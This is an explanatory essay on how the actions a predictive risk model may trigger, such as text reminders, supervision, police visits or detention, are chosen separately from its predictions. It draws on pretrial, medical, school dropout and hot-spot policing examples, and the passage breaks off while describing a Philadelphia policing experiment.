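# Choosing what a model's predictions may trigger, separately from the predictions themselves

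## From a prediction to an action

A predictive risk model estimates how likely an outcome is for a person, place or case, such as a burglary on a particular block, sepsis in a hospital patient, harm to a child or a suicide attempt. The estimate is called a risk score. Courts, police forces, hospitals and child welfare agencies use these scores, and companies that run AI chatbots now flag some users in a similar way. A score has no effect until a person or software acts on it. Somebody has to choose that action, and the choice is separate from building the model, because a better forecast does not determine whether a nurse should phone the person or a police officer should visit.

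A court can respond to the same prediction in very different ways. In Boone County, Missouri, court staff score people after an arrest with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that many American jurisdictions use to estimate whether someone awaiting trial will return to court and avoid new arrests. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, a reference card for the court, lists a 60% likelihood of appearing for anyone with the highest failure-to-appear score, which leaves a 40% chance of a missed hearing. The court could send a text message the day before, order weekly check-ins with a supervision officer, or hold the person in jail until trial. Jail would almost rule out a missed hearing, but the person might also lose a job and a home. The 40% estimate is the same in each case and does not by itself favor any of these responses.

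### The steps between data and outcome

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the path into steps and gives each a letter. The first is data about a person (X). For the PSA, these are nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates, according to Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). A model turns the data into a risk score (R). An assessment (Ŷ) then sorts scores into categories, most simply with a threshold above which a case counts as high risk. Next, a decision-maker picks an action (D). The last step is the outcome (Y), which is whether the person appears in court.

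The prediction R has no direct effect on the outcome Y. Telling a caseworker that someone's risk is 80% does not lower the risk, as Raji and colleagues point out; only what the caseworker then does can lower it. This helps explain why models with good accuracy on their training data sometimes fail to improve anyone's outcome, a pattern that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes across courts, hospitals and schools.

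The last letter, Z, stands for the organization's policy. The organization decides whether to adopt a tool, which cases the tool covers, where the category boundaries lie, and which actions the decision-maker may choose from. According to Liu and colleagues, a judge's full range of options before trial includes release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. The organization can rule out any of these before the tool produces any scores.

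This is unusually easy to see with the PSA because its promoters keep the score and the action in different documents. APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, stresses in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that the score alone does not direct a judge to release or detain anyone. Each locality writes its own grid, which matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision. APPR wants detention kept out of the grid because detention depends on legal criteria and a proper hearing, and because judges should use the grid only after they have decided on release.

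Localities have filled in their grids very differently. In Boone County, a person with the top score for both missed hearings and new arrests is assigned Release Level 3, which is release with court-date notices and a weekly check-in. The *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* assigns a person with the same scores to a detention hearing, with maximum supervision if the judge releases them anyway. The judge makes the final decision in both places. Some of the difference could be reasonable, since a top score may correspond to a higher failure rate in one place than in another. But APPR acknowledges that a jurisdiction new to the PSA does not yet know its local rates, and suggests drafting the first grid from the results of the tool's development studies and adjusting it later.

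### What makes up an action channel

The grid in New Orleans and the grid in Boone County are two action channels for one model. An action channel is the set of actions that a system's output may trigger and the route by which it triggers them. Researchers have no settled name for this and mostly use "decisions", "interventions" or "responses", which can refer either to a single choice about one person or to the standing set of options from which that choice is made.

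A full description of a channel includes the action, its severity and whether it can be undone. A defendant can delete a text message but can't get back a month spent in jail. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* already grades automated decisions along these lines, setting impact levels partly by how long a decision lasts and how reversible it is. An earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, ranged from "reversible and brief" at the lowest level to "irreversible and perpetual" at the highest.

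Who carries out the action also matters. A nurse and a police officer may begin a home visit with the same question, but only the officer's visit can end in an arrest.

The remaining part is whether a person decides, and there are more than two possibilities. Software can send a court reminder with nobody looking at the case. A judge with a PSA score has discretion, but the grid supplies a presumed answer, and APPR advises localities to limit the kinds of case in which judges depart from it, so that departures do not become the norm. Medical regulators make finer distinctions. The international framework in FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* rates software partly by whether its output informs a clinician's management of a patient, drives that management, or serves directly to treat or diagnose. The same calculation can therefore fall into different risk categories depending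 on how its output is used.

### How high a score has to be

Decision theory offers a rule for setting the threshold. Let p be the probability that the outcome will happen. Let b be the net benefit of acting on a true case, meaning a person for whom the outcome really would have happened, and let c be the cost of acting on a false alarm, meaning a person for whom it would not. Acting gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. On average it pays when p × b exceeds (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

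p > c / (b + c).

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine about half a century ago. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, review it in a slightly different form, 1 / (r + 1), where r is the cost of failing to act when one should have, divided by the cost of acting when one should not have. The two formulas are identical when r equals b / c. The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost. It is 50% if the two are equal and 10% if the benefit is nine times the cost, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes as being willing to accept nine false alarms for every true case.

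The rule's weakness is that b and c are hard to know. Nixon and colleagues think it never caught on in clinical practice mainly because doctors must put a number on every harm in advance. They propose starting from the probability instead and working out what ratio of harms would justify acting. Their example is a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing any. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat a patient who needs them is at least about 16 times as bad as treating one who doesn't. A doctor who can't put a number on either harm may still feel sure that the ratio is well below 16. Nixon and colleagues recommend waiting and watching in this case.

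The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the values implied by a threshold that somebody has already set. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. By the same logic, an agency that sends police to everyone with a predicted risk above 10% in effect treats the benefit of visiting the right person as nine times the harm of visiting the wrong one, even if nobody there ever discussed it.

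The rule applies under two conditions. First, the score has to be a calibrated probability, so that of all the people with a score of 20%, about 20% go on to have the outcome. The PSA's scores from 1 to 6 can't be read as probabilities until someone has checked them against local results. Second, the agency must be free to act on however many people the rule selects, which it often isn't. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds will fill ten beds, however many patients the rule selects. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats this situation as a separate kind of problem with its own measures. When the number of places is fixed, ranking people by score determines who comes first, but not whether the last person selected should have been selected at all.

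### The same flags, with help or with police

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on c. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people for a crisis with a base rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of them will have it in the coming year. The tool catches 60 of the 100 true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 people, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 555 people flagged, only about one in nine will have the crisis. Most of the list is false alarms because 5% of a very large group is more people than 60% of a small one. This happens with any rare outcome and doesn't mean the tool is especially bad.

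Suppose the agency can choose between two actions, each worth 20 units when it reaches a true case. An offer of help, such as a phone call from a support worker, does 1 unit of harm to a wrongly flagged person. A police visit does 30, because it is frightening, the neighbors may be watching, and the encounter could go wrong. With 60 true cases and 495 people wrongly flagged, the net value is 60 × 20 − 495 × 1 = +705 for the offer of help and 60 × 20 − 495 × 30 = −13,650 for the police visit.

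| Scenario | True cases flagged | False alarms | Offer of help (c = 1) | Police visit (c = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool as it stands | 60 | 495 | +705 | −13,650 |
| Every true case caught | 100 | 495 | +1,505 | −12,850 |
| False alarms halved | 60 | about 248 | about +950 | about −6,200 |
| Base rate of 10%, not 1% | 600 | 450 | +11,550 | −1,500 |
| False alarms down to 40 | 60 | 40 | +1,160 | 0 |

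Even if developers halved the false alarms, the police visits would still do far more harm than good. Catching every true case would hardly help. The benefits of the visits would equal the harm only if false alarms fell to 40, a twelvefold reduction. The tool would then wrongly flag 0.4% of the people without a crisis, instead of 5%.

The threshold rule gives the same answer more quickly. With c = 1 the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. With c = 30 it is 30/50, or 60%. The people on the original list have on average an 11% chance of being true cases, which is above the threshold for a phone call but far below the one for involving the police. Accuracy and action are therefore separate choices, but they constrain each other. Harsher actions require better predictions, so a tool that is good enough for one channel can be dangerous in another.

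The rule allows the agency to reserve police visits for the very highest scores, provided that those scores really exceed 60%. For rare outcomes, hardly anyone may have a risk that high. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) fits a distribution of risk to US data on suicide attempts. In that distribution, the riskiest 1% of patients have about a 15% chance of an attempt within a year. This is their modeled true risk, before any prediction error, and a threshold of 60% would leave most of them out.

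Overall accuracy, the figure most often reported for a new model, hides all of this. The invented tool is right about 9,465 of the 10,000 people, or nearly 95%, but a tool that never flagged anybody would score 99%. Flores and colleagues explain that ranking models by accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, so in criminal sentencing a wrongful imprisonment would count the same as a wrongful release. They used a language model to survey papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at both ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability. More than half of the relevant papers at each used it. Net benefit is a better measure because it accounts for how harmful each kind of error is. It credits a model for its true cases and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by the odds at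 the chosen threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* compares the result with treating everybody and treating nobody. In the invented example, phoning all 10,000 people would score −7,900, so the forecast is worth using there.

### Real actions, from a text message to a jail cell

Some actions are so mild that they need no forecast. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 5,709 public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, to receive text reminders before their hearings or no reminders. Judges issued warrants for a missed first hearing to 12.1% of the clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. The share who went to jail over a missed date fell from 6.2% to 4.8%. Most recipients would have avoided a warrant anyway, so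 most of the messages were false alarms under the threshold rule. That hardly mattered, because the program cost about 60 cents per person per case, and 107 of the 2,898 people in the reminder group opted out, 57 of them because the number was wrong. With c that small, the threshold is below nearly everyone's risk, and the sensible policy is to text everyone, as the City of New Orleans does at all five of its risk levels.

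Ross and colleagues asked how accurately a model would have to predict suicide attempts before American primary care clinics could use it cost-effectively, which they defined as spending at most $150,000 per year of healthy life gained. They compared two responses to a flagged patient, a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, at about $96 a year in health care costs, and a course of cognitive behavioral therapy, at $1,088. A model that flags only 5% of the people who will not attempt suicide would need to flag at least 17.0% of those who will to justify the safety plan and calls, and at least 35.7% to justify the therapy. The ranges around these estimates overlap, so the exact gap is uncertain.

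The therapy is also more effective than the phone calls, a difference the invented example left out by giving both actions the same b. In the simulation, a model that caught 25% of future attempts would reduce suicide deaths by 1.6 per 100,000 people a year if it led to therapy and by 0.5 if it led to calls. At that accuracy, however, only the calls would meet the cost limit, so a clinic with such a model would have to choose between saving more lives and staying within the limit. Either program could be worth its cost even if more than 98 in 100 flags were false alarms, because the required share of true cases among the people flagged is only 0.8% for the calls and 1.7% for the therapy.

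In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Mayson asked the bail reform movement how likely a defendant must be to commit a crime to justify jailing them, or restraining them in lesser ways such as GPS monitoring. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), tried to find an answer by asking survey respondents to choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.

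Unlike a phone call, detention hurts the person even when the forecast is right, so the net benefit b is the harm of the crime averted minus the harm of the jail time. If a month in jail is as bad as the assault it prevents, b is zero and the threshold is 100%. Only the prospect of something worse than an assault could lower the threshold. Stevenson and Mayson cite studies of one widely used tool in which even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offense within a month, so a court would have to jail forty people for a month each to avert one such offense. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who warrant detention on these grounds.

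The true risk is higher than 2.5%, because rearrest misses the crimes that police never solve, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. A more serious objection, which Stevenson and Mayson raise themselves, is that many people feel an arrested person's suffering should count for less than a victim's. They answer that the presumption of innocence forbids this discount, though they admit that the intuition is strong. Improving the model would not help settle that dispute, because it is about the value of c. The law can also rule out an action whatever the result of the calculation.

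All of these totals also depend on whether the action works, not only on whether the model flags the right people. The total of +705 for the invented offer of help assumed that all 60 true cases benefited. If the model and the list stayed the same but the call changed the outcome for only 20 of them, and the other 40 calls each counted as −1, like any false alarm, the total would be −135.

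## Predicting an outcome versus knowing what an action will change

A risk score can't be used to determine whether a phone call will change the outcome for 60 people or only for 20, because that depends on the call. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work, and a policymaker in a drought has to decide whether to invest in a rain dance. A good forecast is enough to decide about the umbrella, because everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain. The decision about the rain dance depends on whether dancing makes it rain, which even a perfectly accurate forecast can't establish.

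The same point in symbols: let D be the action, Y the outcome and π(D, Y) the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D).

The first term is the direct benefit of the action. Its size depends on Y (an umbrella is more useful in a downpour), so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the benefit from changing the outcome. It depends on ∂Y/∂D, the effect of the action on the outcome, which a forecast can't provide. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain, and the first term is zero for a rain dance, which has no direct benefit.

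Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterward. They trained a model on claims from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself can cause them, so forecasting them would partly mean predicting the surgery's effect. In their simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Even this decision depends on an assumption about effects, that the riskiest patients do not benefit unusually much from a new joint. The researchers looked for signs that these patients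 might benefit more, such as more doctor's visits for joint pain, and found no significant differences.

They also list bail as a prediction problem. Unlike an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, jail does change whether someone misses a hearing, but its effect is known in advance. Raji and colleagues treat prediction as sufficient whenever the decision-maker already knows how the action changes the outcome. Supervised release doesn't meet that condition, because it can mean anything from electronic monitoring to counseling, and Liu, Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on it as mixed. Closer surveillance can produce more violations, because there are more conditions to break. Courts nevertheless use the same scores to decide whom to supervise and whom to jail.

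### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two questions. P(Y | D = 1) is the probability of the outcome among cases where the action was taken. P(Y | do(D = 1)) is the probability of the outcome if someone took the action in every case, including those that would not normally receive it.

Suppose a school district tutors the 10% of its students who are struggling most. Tutoring cuts their risk of dropping out from 40% to 30%. The other students have a risk of 8%, which tutoring would cut to 5%. In the district's records, 30% of tutored students drop out and only 8% of the rest do, so a forecaster is right to treat tutoring as a warning sign, even though it lowers the risk in both groups. The dropout rate would be 7.5% if the district tutored everybody, written P(Y | do(D = 1)), and 11.2% if it tutored nobody, written P(Y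 | do(D = 0)).

A model trained on ordinary records learns how likely an outcome is. A randomized trial measures how an action changes that likelihood, because chance decides who receives the action and the two groups are otherwise alike on average.

### What a forecast is worth

The value of a prediction is the best result a decision-maker can expect with it, minus the best result without it. Let A be the set of allowed actions, R the prediction and u(a) the net result of taking action a. Then

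value = E[ max over a in A of E[u(a) | R] ] − max over a in A of E[u(a)].

In the first term, the decision-maker sees R before choosing an action, and the outer E averages over the possible predictions. In the second term, the decision-maker must choose the same action for every case.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a person loses 10 units by getting soaked and 2 by carrying an umbrella. Without a forecast, it is best to carry the umbrella every day, for a daily loss of 2, since leaving it at home loses 3 on average. With a perfect forecast, the person carries it only on rainy days and loses 0.6 a day on average, so the forecast is worth 1.4 a day. A perfectly calibrated forecast that is always either 25% or 35% is worth nothing, because both values are above the 20% set by the threshold rule and the person still carries the umbrella every day.

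In general, a prediction has value only if it changes what somebody does. If the same action is best for every possible R, the first term is the average result of that action. The second term is the same average, so the difference is zero.

A prediction's value depends as much on the available actions as on the model. A perfect rain forecast is worthless if there are no umbrellas and the only option is a rain dance that doesn't work. A score that ranks defendants adds nothing if the court texts everyone anyway, but it would start to matter if the court also offered free rides and could afford them for only some people. An agency can therefore make the same model more useful by adding a response, or useless by removing one.

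### Choosing by risk or by effect

When a program has too few places for everyone, the agency has to rank cases, and it can do this in two ways. Let X be what the agency knows about a case, and let Y be 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Y(0) is the outcome the case would have without the action, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. E[ · | X] is the average over cases with the same X.

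Choosing by risk means taking the cases with the highest E[Y(0) | X], the chance of the bad outcome if nobody acts. Choosing by effect means taking those with the greatest treatment effect. Raji and colleagues write the effect as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], which suits an outcome that people want more of, such as graduation. When the outcome is bad, a helpful action makes this number negative, so the agency flips the sign and takes the cases with the largest E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the drop in risk.

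Suppose an agency can act at 100 of 200 places. Acting cuts the risk of a bad outcome from 80% to 78% at the 100 places in group A, and from 40% to 20% at the 100 in group B. If the agency does nothing, it should expect 120 bad outcomes.

| Where the agency acts | Prevented | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (highest risk) | 2 | 118 |
| Group B (greatest effect) | 20 | 100 |
| 100 places drawn at random from both | 11 | 109 |

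Choosing by risk does worse here than choosing at random, even though the forecast is exactly right for both groups. A more accurate model would only make the agency more confident in choosing group A. If each visit costs $1,000, preventing one outcome costs $50,000 in group A and $5,000 in group B.

Nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same place, because a place either gets the action or doesn't. The agency therefore has to estimate the effect by comparing groups.

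### When a forecast identifies the right action

The agency often has several possible actions, so it must choose the right one for each person as well as decide who gets one. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) study when predicting the outcome helps with that choice. In their model, each person has hidden conditions that together determine the outcome. A planner can measure something about the person and then change one of the conditions, at a cost. They define a measurement's "action value" as the improvement in outcomes under the best policy based on it, minus the cost of the actions.

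In the paper's main illustration, the outcome is good only if two conditions are both good. One of the settings it uses can be described with 160 students. Ninety have enough money and know enough calculus, and will stay in college. Thirty lack only money, 30 lack only calculus, and 10 lack both. The college can give each student either financial aid or tutoring, and each option costs half the value of a student staying.

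Suppose the college can predict perfectly which 70 students will leave. If it tutors all of them, 30 stay, at a cost of 35, for a net loss of 5. Aid gives the same result. The best policy is to do nothing, so the perfect prediction has an action value of zero. Suppose instead that the college knows only which 40 students are short of money, which is a much worse predictor of leaving. If it gives aid to those 40, 30 of them stay, for a net gain of 10. If it knows only which 30 students lack calculus, it can tutor exactly those students, for a net gain of 15.

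In this example, ranking the measurements by action value reverses their ranking by predictive value. The effect weakens but remains when the penalty for each action is smaller. With a penalty of a tenth of a success per action, the perfect forecast has an action value of 23, and each of the other measurements has 44.

Liu, Barocas and colleagues then prove a general version. Predicting the outcome is the best measurement only if a single action would produce a good outcome for every person, whatever their hidden conditions. Otherwise, some other measurement is better. The proof constructs one, a test that flags only the people for whom the planner's best action would work, which saves the resources needed to act on the rest. They extend this result to sets of measurements, where an outcome prediction can usually be replaced with something better unless it was redundant or a single action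 would produce a good outcome for everyone it singles out.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It treats every condition and outcome as simply good or bad, and it assumes that the planner knows exactly how the conditions produce the outcome and that each action reliably changes one condition. It also lets the planner measure any combination of conditions, including ones for which no test exists. The theorem therefore shows that a better measurement is possible in principle, but a college may have no way of getting it. Some better measurements are ordinary, though. A diagnostic calculus test is better for deciding whom to tutor than midterm grades, which are good for predicting who will leave. In medicine, the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is more useful for choosing a treatment than a cough, which fits many illnesses.

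### A trial of student-aid reminders

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used a large experiment to compare the two ways of choosing people. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 randomly assigned more than 53,000 community college students who hadn't yet renewed to get either extra texts and emails about it or only the college's usual emails. In 2017, half of the 25,167 students got the extra reminders, and 43% of them filed by the June 30 priority deadline, compared with 37% of the other half. In 2018, with 40,638 students, the shares were 50% with the reminders and 38% without.

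Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university had been able to remind only half the students. Because the messages had gone to randomly chosen students, they could estimate the result of any rule for choosing that half. They fitted their models on part of the data and tested each rule on students the models hadn't seen.

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the full benefit |
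|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest estimated effect | About 68% |
| Those with the largest effect in a simpler model built on the filing prediction | About 75% |

The reminder helped least among the students who seemed to need it most. Athey and colleagues think a weak nudge works on people who are already close to filing but does little for those who are far from it. Some of the students who were far from filing had already dropped out of college, and dropouts responded less.

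This is strong evidence that choosing by risk can be worse than choosing at random, since it comes from random assignment and a test on fresh data, but it doesn't show that this is usual. A different action, such as sitting down with a student to fill in the form, might have worked best for the students whom the texts didn't help. Athey and colleagues expect the pattern to vary from case to case, though they cite a similar result from a 2018 study by Ascarza, in which a company's offers to keep customers from leaving did considerably worse when aimed at those most likely to leave than at those most likely to respond. They also found no sign that a reminder discouraged anyone, so there was no real need to ration the texts. The best policy may be to remind everyone and spend the effort saved on ranking on a second, stronger action for those who still don't file.

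### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

By 2015 more than half of American public schools had some system for predicting which students would drop out. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state launched in 2012, scores every public school student in grades 5 to 8 and labels about 11% of them high-risk. The state recommends that schools attend to these students first but lets each school choose the response, which might be tutoring, counseling or something else.

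*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the predictions were good. The scores overstated students' risk of not graduating on time, but ranked students in roughly the right order. Among some 215,000 students, nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

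Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped students. The state assigns labels by applying a cutoff to a continuous score, so students just on either side of the cutoff are nearly identical except for the label. If the high-risk label leads to useful help, students who barely received it should graduate more often than those who barely missed it. In a comparison of 1,888 students, they did so by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12.

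The data are consistent with a large benefit as well as with none, so they don't prove that the system failed. Five points is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design also covers only students near the cutoff. After nine years of accurate predictions, the benefit was still uncertain. Earlier randomized trials of such systems weren't encouraging either. In one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades didn't change. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to help the students who were flagged. Whether staff can follow up on flags is a separate problem.

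The results were better at Georgia State University, where a six-year randomized trial of a data-driven advising program found a 7-point rise in graduation, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues. That trial tested a defined form of advising along with the data, but the program and the students were also different, so the comparison doesn't show why the results were better.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything the state knew about a student, and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and local incomes. They then used each model to pick the 11% of about 40,000 students at highest risk of not graduating on time. Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model. The full model was more accurate, but if help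 adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any student who isn't already near-certain to graduate, both groups gain the same amount.

The argument depends on that "if", which assumes equal effects across students with quite different records. The New York trial shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Here, though, an error could favor either model. Students in the school-level group had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues think they may respond better to help for that reason. However, the simpler method overlooks struggling students in good schools.

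The main attraction of predicting risk for schools rather than individual students is the larger set of possible actions. A state can give a school smaller classes or a better building, which a school can't do for one student. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting for schools or districts was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The approach works because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that most of a student's risk can be predicted from their school. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City.

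### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spend can improve its model or offer the action to more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out which does more good. Suppose the agency can help a share α of the population, and its model explains a share γ² of the variation in how much people would benefit. If benefits follow a bell curve, the gain from a small increase in α, divided by the gain from an equally small increase in γ, is approximately

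γ / α.

If a program has room for 1% of the population and its model explains 1% of the variation, so that γ is 0.1, the ratio is 10. Expanding the program is then the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as an equal step in prediction. When the benefit is all-or-nothing, such as finding a job, Perdomo's formula gives a ratio of about 100 for the same figures. At equal cost, improving the model is the better investment if the program is already large or the predictions are very poor. With room for 30% of people and the same γ, the first ratio is one third.

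Intuitively, if nearly everyone benefits, helping two people does more good than searching for the one who would benefit more. Perdomo therefore limits the result to goods such as vaccines, cash and tutoring, and to programs smaller than the group who would gain from them. It doesn't apply to actions that harm some recipients, because predictions then also help decide whom to leave out, so it doesn't justify sending police to more addresses. The result also assumes that the agency knows its costs and that its model predicts the benefit itself. Further investment in a model that predicts only risk is harder to justify, unless risk and benefit are correlated.

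### The case for choosing by risk

Most agencies choose cases by risk, and one good reason is that effects are much harder to estimate. A risk model needs records of what happened to people, while an effect model needs records of what happened to similar people with and without the action, which requires either an experiment or strong assumptions. Liu, Raji and colleagues list these assumptions: no unrecorded factor influenced both who got the action and what happened to them, every kind of case had some chance of getting the action and of not getting it, and acting on one case doesn't affect another. The last assumption fails if a patrol pushes crime into the next street.

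Experiments also have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 80 places in each arm to detect group B's drop from 40% to 20%, and more than 6,000 to detect group A's drop from 80% to 78%. Differences in effect between individuals are even harder to estimate. Even with 25,000 students, Athey and colleagues found that their model exaggerated these differences, and a simple formula based on predicted filing beat the elaborate estimate of effects. An agency also has to repeat the work for each new action, whereas it can reuse a risk score, as Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*.

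The other reason is moral, since an agency may want to help the most deprived even if others would gain more from the same money. Haushofer and colleagues, in a 2022 study of anti-poverty programs that Liu, Raji and colleagues cite, call this targeting on "deprivation" rather than on "impact". The US housing department took this approach to homelessness when it required cities to put the most vulnerable people first. Liu, Raji and colleagues also quote pretrial guidance that tells courts to reserve scarce services for the people "least likely to succeed".

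This aim is defensible, but the agency should know the tradeoff. In the example with 100 places, preferring group A makes sense only if preventing a bad outcome there is worth at least ten times as much as preventing one in group B. Some people would accept that ratio if group A were desperate enough, but many would not. The moral argument is also weakest where the help barely works, because a 2-point reduction does little for the worst-off. Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that the agency should then look for a more intensive action for these people.

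### When a risk score is good enough

The two rules often pick the same people, so there is often no need to choose between them. An action can't reduce a risk by more than the risk itself, so someone with a 2% chance of a bad outcome can gain at most 2 percentage points. When places are scarce, a low score is therefore a fairly safe reason to leave someone out. High scores are less informative, because the action may still do little for people at high risk.

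Fernández-Loría and colleagues explain that a score ranks people correctly by effect when it tracks whatever makes the effect vary. The simplest case is an action that removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, as a vaccine might. An action might instead divide everyone's odds by the same number, which is the assumption behind the simple formula that did so well in New York. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of action takes off the risk.

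| Risk without the action | Action that halves the risk | Action that halves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 10 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 16.7 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 4.5 |

Up to a risk of 50%, the two columns rank people in the same order, so choosing the people at highest risk also means choosing those the action would affect most. The rankings differ near certainty, where halving the odds barely lowers the risk. A risk score may therefore work well for rare outcomes, such as suicide attempts, if the action works in either of these ways. It may work badly for common outcomes, such as missing a filing deadline.

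How much the agency needs to know also depends on the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that if it has 1,000 places, it only needs to identify the right 1,000 people, not rank them or estimate exactly how much each would benefit. If each action has to justify its own cost, the size of the benefit matters too.

An agency can test whether its highest-risk cases benefit most from an action without building a full model of effects. It can group cases into bands by risk score, take the action for a random sample in each band, and compare their outcomes with those of the other cases in the band. If the benefit rises with the score, the agency can keep choosing cases by risk. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how to use the same results to convert scores into estimates of benefit. If the top band benefits least, as the unlikely filers did in New York, the highest-risk cases need a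 different action.

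## Police responses tested at high-crime places

Police departments can run tests like this on places instead of people. Crime is so concentrated that even a simple map of past incidents predicts much of it. *The effects of community-infused problem-oriented policing in crime hot spots* (Taylor, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research showing that 5% or less of a city's street blocks account for about half of its crime, and that the pattern is fairly stable from year to year. A hot spot may be a single address, an intersection or a cluster of blocks. *Can Policing Increase Participation?* (Naftel, 2025) cites surveys in which 91% of large American police agencies reported using some form of hot spots policing.

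Police can patrol a hot spot by car or on foot, watch known offenders there, or persuade a landlord to fix the lights. Several randomized trials have tested such responses, but most were too small to produce clear results.

### Looking for the cause first

The standard response to a hot spot is more police presence. In 1979 Herman Goldstein objected that police forces had become preoccupied with means, such as staffing, and had lost sight of the problems they were meant to solve. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) retells his example of a British bus company whose drivers smiled and waved as they drove past people waiting at bus stops. The company explained that drivers couldn't keep to the timetable if they stopped for passengers.

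Goldstein's alternative was problem-oriented policing, which John Eck and William Spelman later divided into four steps, known as SARA. Scanning means identifying a recurring problem, such as burglaries on a few residential streets. Analysis means finding out why it recurs. Officers might read the crime reports, talk to victims and find that most burglars get in from an alley behind the houses. The response should fit that cause, so lockable gates across the alley may prevent more burglaries than a patrol car at the front. Assessment means checking whether burglaries fell, ideally by comparing the streets with similar ones that have no gates.

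Police in Enfield, a London borough, used alley gates in this way. Burglaries fell by 59% at the houses with gates and by 10% at nearby houses without them. The main difficulty was getting permission. Every resident had to agree, but some of the houses were rentals whose owners lived elsewhere, so the police had the requirement lowered to 98%.

A burglary forecast could pick out the right streets without showing how burglars get in. The analysis step identifies the condition to change, which is the kind of measurement Liu, Barocas and colleagues recommend for choosing among actions.

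### One forecast and three responses in Philadelphia

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) gave police districts forecasts from the same program and varied how officers responded. The program, HunchLab, divided the city into cells of 500 by 500 feet, each slightly bigger than a city block. It used past crime, the time and season, and local features such as bus stops, schools and vacant housing to estimate how many crimes to expect in each cell during the next shift.

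Twenty districts took part. The researchers sorted them into groups of four with similar levels of crime and similar populations, then randomly assigned one district in each group to each of four conditions:

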